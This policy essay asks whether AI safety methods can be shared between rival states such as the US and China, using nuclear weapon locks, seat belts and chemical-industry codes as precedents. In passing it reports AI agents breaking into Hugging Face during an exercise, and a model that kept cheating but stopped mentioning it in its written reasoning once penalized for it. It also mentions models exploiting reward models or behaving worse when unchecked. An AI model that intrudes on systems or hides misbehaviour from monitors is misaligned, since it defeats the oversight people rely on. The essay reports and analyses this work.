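How separable a safety device is from the weapon it protects depends on how the donor shares it. A permissive action link (PAL), a lock for nuclear weapons, is highly separable as an idea, and McNaughton could describe one in a public speech. Commenting on a rival's own lock design may help the rival improve its warhead. A finished lock is hardly separable at all, because installing it may require each side to tell the other how a weapon is built inside.

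How much is shared also matters, because a complete catalog of precise orbits would reveal far more than one collision warning. Even when the help doesn't improve any weapon, both sides may have secrets to protect, such as how American locks work and the dimensions of Russian warhead cores.

Safety technology does not strictly have to be separable from military capability for a transfer to succeed. The United States knowingly improved French missiles because it wanted France to have a more effective force. It also helped keep Russian weapon scientists competent because it thought incompetent ones were more dangerous. It set limits in both cases, withholding a navigation system from France and fast computers from Russia. A donor can accept some gain in the recipient's capability if it sees that gain as harmless or useful, which is much more likely with an ally or a weakened rival than with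 a rising rival.

Separability is not sufficient either. China refused to study vibrations from mining with the Americans in order to protect its test data, even though the project had nothing to do with building warheads. Pakistan turned down sensors that would have revealed nothing about American bombs. Most carmakers ignored the seat belt for years, although it was about as separable as a safety device can be.

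Separability mainly makes a transfer less risky for the donor, but it can also make the transfer less useful. When a donor gives only the general idea, the recipient has to do the engineering. The Soviet Union had the designers to do that. A country with a new arsenal and few specialists might get much less from the same speech, although its weapons may be the ones that most need locks.

### From transfer to adoption

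A transfer is complete when the recipient has the idea, equipment or advice. Adoption, meaning routine use, can take years longer, as it did with Swedish seat belts.

The Cuban missile crisis alarmed the Soviet Union and the A. Q. Khan scandal alarmed Pakistan, so both had their own reasons to act. American information may have helped, but it would probably have changed little if neither country had seen a danger.

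Russian engineers closed much of the gap by designing and testing their own monitoring system. The French had a smaller gap to close because they were improving designs they already understood, and the only evidence that the talks helped them comes from their own statements.

China never received nuclear weapon locks, so it had none to adopt. Training probably mattered most for securing nuclear material, if Hecker is right that civilian specialists passed American methods on to the weapon complex. Collision warnings became more useful to satellite operators once the messages included the likely errors. China also had more satellites to lose by the time it contacted NASA in 2025. Little is known about what Russia does with the warnings it receives.

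Laws and fines did the most to increase seat belt use, though more comfortable belts and reminders also helped somewhat. Responsible Care had no comparable penalty, so it relied on its members' self-interest, which gave them more reason to prevent accidents than to cut pollution.

### Conditions that helped

None of these conditions guarantees success, and each has exceptions among the eight cases.

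1. The donor would suffer from the recipient's accident. This motivated the collision warnings and Responsible Care. But Volvo released its patent although a crash in a rival's car did it little harm, and the United States refused China locks despite the danger of an unauthorized launch.

2. The recipient wants the help for its own reasons. Soviet leaders wanted tighter control after the Cuban crisis, and Russian specialists wanted technical safeguards after Chernobyl. China wanted locks too and did not get them. American drivers had good reason to wear belts, but most did not until the law required it.

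3. The donor can share something useful without giving away much else. The idea of a PAL, the solvent for removing explosive and the collision warnings all met this condition. The missile help to France did not, and Washington gave it anyway.

4. For complex help, specialists from both sides can work together over several years. Joint work helped in Russia, and meetings between plant managers probably helped chemical companies prevent accidents. On the other hand, the French talks began without much earlier work on safety, and decades of contact with Chinese scientists produced no locks.

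5. The recipient can check the help, adapt it or build its own version. The Soviet Union built its own locks, Russia designed its own monitoring system and China checked a collision warning with its own tracking. Finished foreign equipment can still be acceptable if it stays outside the weapon, as the blankets and containers for Russia did.

6. Political leaders and the law allow the transfer. A 2009 law made it easier to send the collision warnings, and support from both presidents got the Russian exchange moving quickly. Yet the first Russian workshops took place without a formal agreement, and Washington paid for protective gear in Pakistan after one of its own legal analyses had called such aid illegal.

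7. Somebody can see whether the recipient uses the help, or punish it for not doing so. Fines got German drivers to wear belts, and the mock-up store in Moscow let Americans watch the equipment work. The Soviet Union, however, installed locks without any American inspection, and chemical companies that had to pass outside audits did not measurably improve.

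## Whether AI safety methods can be shared in the same way

Jason Matheny, who founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and later ran RAND, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The phrase suggests a safety measure that a country would be glad for its rivals to have too. Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised Congress and the president. Its 2021 final report discussed how to authorize the use of weapons. The commission wanted people to remain accountable for what autonomous weapons do, but thought that once a person had approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the machine could carry out the rest without supervision at every step.

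Engineers could build literal locks for some AI systems. An armed drone could require a code before it fires, and a developer could encrypt a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it does, so that a stolen copy would not run.

But a lock on a warhead only stops people who don't have the code. In July 2026, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. Nobody had stolen the agents, so a lock would not have prevented the break-in. Much of AI safety deals with systems that misbehave after authorized people switch them on, so it is more like preventing a warhead from going off in a fire than like locking one.

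### RAND's case for avoiding technical subjects

In January 2025 RAND, which Matheny was running by then, took a cautious view of sharing, warning that many safety methods also make AI systems more capable, in any of three ways. Some methods do this directly, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers. Others need adapting first. For example, a developer could turn a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks into training material for cyberattacks. Research on how models work can also lead to discoveries that make them cheaper to run without making them safer.

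RAND therefore preferred talks on subjects such as risk management and "red lines", thresholds at which a model's abilities or behavior call for more caution. The two countries could also share their experience of running a government safety institute. RAND thought the United States might learn more from such talks than from technical ones, because China's existing AI regulations all required some form of incident reporting, which the United States was still only discussing.

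The obvious objection is that China's excellent researchers will find most of these methods anyway. RAND accepted this in part, but replied that even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress sped up. This reply is convincing for secret methods, but it doesn't apply to those already published, which include many of the methods discussed below.

RAND also overstates how much the PAL exchange with the Soviet Union depended on earlier contact between specialists, since the Soviets received only a simple idea.

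Others want the talks to be more technical. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical best practices on subjects like cybersecurity and reliability, without negotiating over export controls or access to American models. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a technical subject can still be highly separable. A donor can explain some technical rules in a sentence without improving anyone's model, and RAND admits that even non-technical advice could encourage China to use AI more boldly.

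### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examine particular areas of research. They consider four risks:

1. The work could make the most advanced AI anywhere more capable, which a country would dislike if it had hoped to be the only one to benefit.
2. It could help a rival catch up.
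3. It could expose other secrets. To estimate the damage that an AI-assisted cyberattack might do, for example, researchers may need to know the weak points of a country's networks.
4. It could give a rival an opportunity to do harm, such as hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification to be one of the two easier areas. It means confirming a claim about an AI system or a data center, such as how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Confirming the figure does not improve the model. But inspectors might notice how a data center protects itself, so the two sides would have to limit what inspectors could see. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. The filtered cables at the 1988 nuclear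 tests solved a similar problem.

Protocols are the other area where sharing is easier. These are written procedures, such as what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing a protocol reveals little when it records what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies often push for international standards that favor their own products.

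Infrastructure is harder to share because it has many uses. A computing cluster bought for safety research can also train a more powerful model. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for general software that runs tests, because it carries little risk.

The last area is testing. Testers try to get the best performance out of a model so that they don't underestimate the danger, and their techniques can also improve models in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers now build that instruction into their products.

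Bucknall and colleagues rank the areas by risk and leave the benefits for later research, so an area can rank well because little happens in it. The chemical industry's codes were also easy to share, but they did not reduce pollution. The paper does not conclude that governments should avoid the two harder areas.

### Six methods compared

The table applies the previous section's conditions to six kinds of safety method. Capability spillover is a gain in an AI system's performance from a method meant to make it safer.

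| Method | Closest precedent | Capability spillover | Tacit knowledge needed | Can the recipient check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training: teaching a model to give answers that people rate highly | The fast computers Russia wanted, useful for both warhead safety and design | High | Moderate | Yes, by comparing the model before and after |
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | Joint physics research with Russia | Occasional and hard to predict | High | Partly, by repeating the work on its own models |
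| Dangerous-capability tests: measuring whether a model could help cause serious harm | Negative guidance for France | Low for the software, higher for test questions and prompting tricks | Considerable | Yes, by running them |
| The reasoning rule: not training on a model's written reasoning | The two-man rule | Almost none | Little | Yes, with small experiments |
| Incident reports: telling others what went wrong | Collision warnings | Low | Little for an alert, more for an investigation | Often, from its own records |
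| Weight protection: keeping thieves from copying a model | The vault sensors shown near Beijing | None directly | High | Yes for a published standard, less so for foreign hardware |

Interpretability is the hardest of the six methods to judge in advance. Its main purpose is to provide evidence that a model is safe enough for its intended use, but nobody can predict which findings will also lead to the more compute-efficient designs that worry RAND. Such designs are especially valuable to Chinese developers, who have trouble buying advanced chips. A donor that wanted to avoid contributing to these designs would have to withhold all interpretability findings, many of which researchers publish anyway.

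Dangerous-capability tests resemble negative guidance because developers can use the scores to see whether they are getting closer to a capability. This reassures developers that want to avoid the capability, but it also helps those that want to build it. A donor can lower the risk by sharing the testing software and withholding the most sensitive questions. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of secure setups in which one party tests a model without revealing the test data. These setups serve the same purpose as the mock-up warhead store in Moscow.

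The reasoning rule concerns models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, usually with the help of another model, to check for problems. In March 2025, researchers at OpenAI published experiments in which they penalized a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intent to cheat. The model kept cheating but wrote about it less, so the researchers advised developers not to apply strong pressure of this kind. A developer who follows this advice gives up one way of shaping the model but can still use its written reasoning to detect problems.

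This method is the most like the PAL idea McNaughton described in his 1962 speech of the six. It takes a few sentences to explain, does not make a model more capable, and gives the recipient something it should want for its own sake. The donor cannot easily see whether a rival follows the rule, but the United States had the same problem with PALs because it could not see inside Soviet missiles.

An incident alert lets other countries respond while the incident is still happening, and a later investigation helps developers avoid repeating it. Existing public databases rely on news articles, so they miss incidents that companies keep quiet. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that governments start by agreeing on a common definition of an incident, which would let them exchange records from their own reporting systems.

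An AI incident report can be more sensitive than a collision warning, because a flaw in a widely used model can remain dangerous for months. Countries may therefore have to send a brief alert first and share the details only after developers have fixed the flaw.

Protecting model weights from theft is the AI safety method most like a PAL. The United States has some reason to want Chinese models protected, because criminals or terrorists who stole a powerful model would get its abilities without having to train it. Bucknall and colleagues propose common standards, similar to the international ones for encryption equipment, with each country building its own version. This would avoid the fear of a hidden kill switch that made American locks unattractive to Pakistan. But several leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and security against theft would not keep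 those models from criminals or terrorists.

### How preference training works

Preference training, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the clearest example of a safety method that also improves capabilities. It starts with a model trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Such a model contains a lot of knowledge but often produces rambling text or continues a question instead of answering it.

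The developer has the model write two answers to the same request and asks a person to choose the better one. For example, the request might be for advice on cleaning a bathroom. Most people would choose a clear answer that warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, which produces a poisonous gas, over a vague answer that leaves the warning out.

After many thousands of such choices, the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives each answer a score, r, and the usual formula turns two scores into a probability:

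P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the scores are equal, the formula gives 50 percent. If A scores 2 points higher, it gives about 88 percent.

The developer then trains the original model to write answers that score well. Without a limit, the model would drift toward strange answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model, so the developer subtracts a penalty for moving away from where the model started. Training aims to maximize the average of

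r − β · ln(p_new / p_old)

p_old and p_new are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after training, and β sets the size of the penalty. In the ideal case, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the model was equally likely to give either bathroom answer before training, the good one scores 0.2 points higher, and β is 0.1. The odds then become e² to 1, so the model gives the good answer about 88 percent of the time. If β is 0.2, that falls to about 73 percent.

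These formulas do not separate safety from usefulness. The person who chose the first answer may have liked its warning, its clarity or both, and the reward model learns from the choice either way. RAND points out that the method can also train a model to follow Chinese Communist Party ideology if the raters reward that.

Preference training is hard to separate from capability, but it spread without help from a donor. Developers published how it works, and every company that sells a chatbot wants one that answers users' questions. Chinese researchers have also extended the method. Bucknall and colleagues give preference training as their example of a safety method that improves performance, and they cite *Safe RLHF*, a 2023 paper from a group at Peking University. That group trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then maximized helpfulness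 while keeping harm under a limit. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported in 2025 that it had trained its R1 model for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

Some of the skill is tacit, such as writing instructions that thousands of raters understand in the same way, or noticing when a model has learned to flatter people instead of helping them. But a developer can see the results in its own model and improve by trial and error, so it doesn't need in-person help from a rival's engineers.

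The US government can therefore no longer decide whether China gets preference training, but it can still influence what developers use the method for. Instructions for raters on which requests a model should refuse contain little that would make the model more capable. OpenAI has published its rules for how its models should behave, and in February 2025 it placed them in the public domain in writing. No one can show a similar written dedication for Volvo's patent.

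### A safer AI system can also be a better weapon

The locks on nuclear weapons (PALs) do not make the weapons more powerful, and generals worried that they would make them less dependable. AI is different because a system that reliably does what it is told is a better product and can be a better weapon. For example, an army has good reason to keep an AI system out of battle if it cannot trust the system to tell a tank from a bus. A method that fixes this problem protects the people on the bus, but it also gives the army a weapon it can use.

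RAND describes several ways in which sharing AI safety methods with China could hurt the United States. More dependable AI could make China a stronger competitor. China might also put systems that are slightly safer but still unreliable into military use, where they could start a crisis, or into important civilian jobs, where an accident could spread beyond China's borders. American officials raised a similar objection to locks for Soviet and Pakistani weapons, but they feared only that the recipient would use its weapons more boldly, whereas an AI safety method may also improve the weapon itself.

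The reply is that a safety method that also makes money is much easier to get adopted, so a donor has less reason to worry that it will go unused. The American armed forces resisted PALs, and drivers left free seat belts unused until governments fined them. No government had to fine AI companies to get them to use preference training.

This is true of the kinds of safety that customers notice. They soon complain if a model is rude or ignores instructions, but they are much less likely to notice that it would help a stranger plan an attack, or that it behaves worse when nobody is checking. Preventing those problems costs money and can reduce sales, because a cautious model also refuses some harmless requests. Chemical companies likewise had more reason to prevent explosions than pollution.

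Deliberate sharing therefore helps most with methods that earn their users little. These methods, which include the reasoning rule and incident reports, also tend to have little capability spillover, so the donor risks less by sharing them. The difficulty is getting the recipient to use them, as it was with seat belts.

### When shared safety knowledge makes a race more dangerous

Even a method with no spillover could increase risk if developers respond by moving faster. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager have modeled international technology races in which each side weighs safety against its chance of winning. In some models of this kind, sharing safety knowledge raises the total risk.

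A simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose a speed, v₁ and v₂. Winning the race is worth 1, and the first developer's expected payoff is

½ + g(v₁ − v₂) − L · v₁²/k

At equal speeds each has an even chance of winning, and g is how much a lead in speed improves that chance. The probability that the developer causes an accident is v₁²/k, so it rises steeply with speed and falls as safety knowledge, k, improves. L is what the developer loses if it causes an accident.

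The developer does best at the speed where the benefit of a slightly higher chance of winning equals the harm from the added risk. That speed is gk/(2L), which makes its accident probability g²k/(4L²). Better safety knowledge therefore raises the risk. If g is 0.2 and both L and k are 1, each developer chooses a speed of 0.1 and has a 1 percent chance of an accident. If shared research then doubles k, the risk at the old speed would fall to 0.5 percent, but both developers double their speed and the risk rises to 2 percent. Both are worse off, because they face more risk and neither is more likely to win than before.

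The result depends on the assumptions. The model assumes that speed helps a developer only by putting it ahead of its rival, and that nobody can hold the two developers to a slower pace. If the chance of winning depends on the ratio of their speeds rather than the difference, the extra speed exactly cancels the benefit of better safety knowledge. If something else limits speed, such as a shortage of chips, the risk falls to 0.5 percent as hoped. Chip restrictions might therefore make it safer to share safety methods with China, although they also make China less willing to talk.

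The best studies of seat belts found little sign that belted drivers took more risks. This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because AI developers are racing each other and most drivers are not. The model also assumes that safety lets a developer go faster at the same risk. An incident report may instead lead a developer to slow down, by showing that its current speed is more dangerous than it thought.

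### What competitors already share

By late 2026, AI developers were sharing much more about safety than nuclear laboratories ever had. The British government's AI safety institute has published Inspect, a software package for testing models, and a Singaporean foundation offers a similar one called Moonshot. An international network of safety institutes used both in a joint trial. Chinese and British companies alike can download Inspect without asking permission or giving a reason.

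The rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models in the summer of 2025, each using its own safety tests, and both published the results that August. Sandia and its Russian counterpart had tested each other's warhead monitors in much the same way. OpenAI and Anthropic did not have to hand over their models' weights, because each could send questions to the other's models over the internet. Testing models that are still secret would require more trust because, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, joint tests can give outside testers privileged access to the models and the systems around them.

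American testers can examine a Chinese model without any cooperation if its weights are public, whereas a nuclear power could not buy a rival's warhead and take it apart. In September 2025, an American government center published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models that covered their security as well as their abilities.

Chinese developers have adopted some of the same practices on paper. Bucknall and colleagues cite a set of voluntary safety commitments, organized by a Chinese government think tank, that 17 companies signed in the first round. At the 2024 Seoul summit, the Chinese developer Zhipu joined American and European companies in promising to publish safety frameworks. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Companies also signed the Responsible Care codes, and many changed little, which is a reason for caution about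 all such promises, including Western ones.

American and Chinese AI researchers also have better personal contacts than the two countries' weapon scientists had. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written papers with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists from both countries. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* reports that China has set up a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. In January 2025, RAND noted that China had no official body of this kind.

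A paper on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), recommends that the American national laboratories help run future talks. Sandia has relevant experience, but it took part in the exchange with China that ended after the Cox report, and some Chinese officials may remember how that exchange went.

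### The American and Chinese incident channel

The American and Chinese governments have moved more slowly than their scientists. They held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally saw American proposals for limits "as being a trap". The two presidents still agreed in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

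The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. Officials told the newspaper that this changed in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. The Cuban missile crisis had similarly frightened the United States and the Soviet Union before McNaughton's speech on PALs.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round of the new talks. The two presidents then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the official statements side by side. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" for AI.

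The statements did not define "incident". Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. He thought both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

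Chinese commentators raised similar questions. In *What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, wanted the next round of talks to settle which events countries must report, how quickly, and what happens if they don't. It also wanted common definitions of terms such as "major risk".

On November 10, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, as well as alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall in one of the areas that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder, though discussing when and how to test is much safer than swapping test questions. Gilad Abiri (2026), writing for the Chinese outlet Caixin, also thought the talks should turn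 to what developers must do before they release a system.

The Shenzhen summit on November 19 produced less. President Trump said that he and President Xi wanted "minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had also agreed AI should never launch a major military action without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this promise. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

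Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says that competition has nothing to do with keeping humans involved in military decisions, and that American laboratories must stay ahead. Beijing may find the two harder to separate, since its delegation had wanted to discuss export controls in Geneva.

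The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (2026) reported that the next round of the dialogue was set for November 27. The agreements the two governments had reached by then were most like the early collision warnings to China, whose usefulness depended on who received them. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu likewise asks "who sits at each end" of the AI channel.
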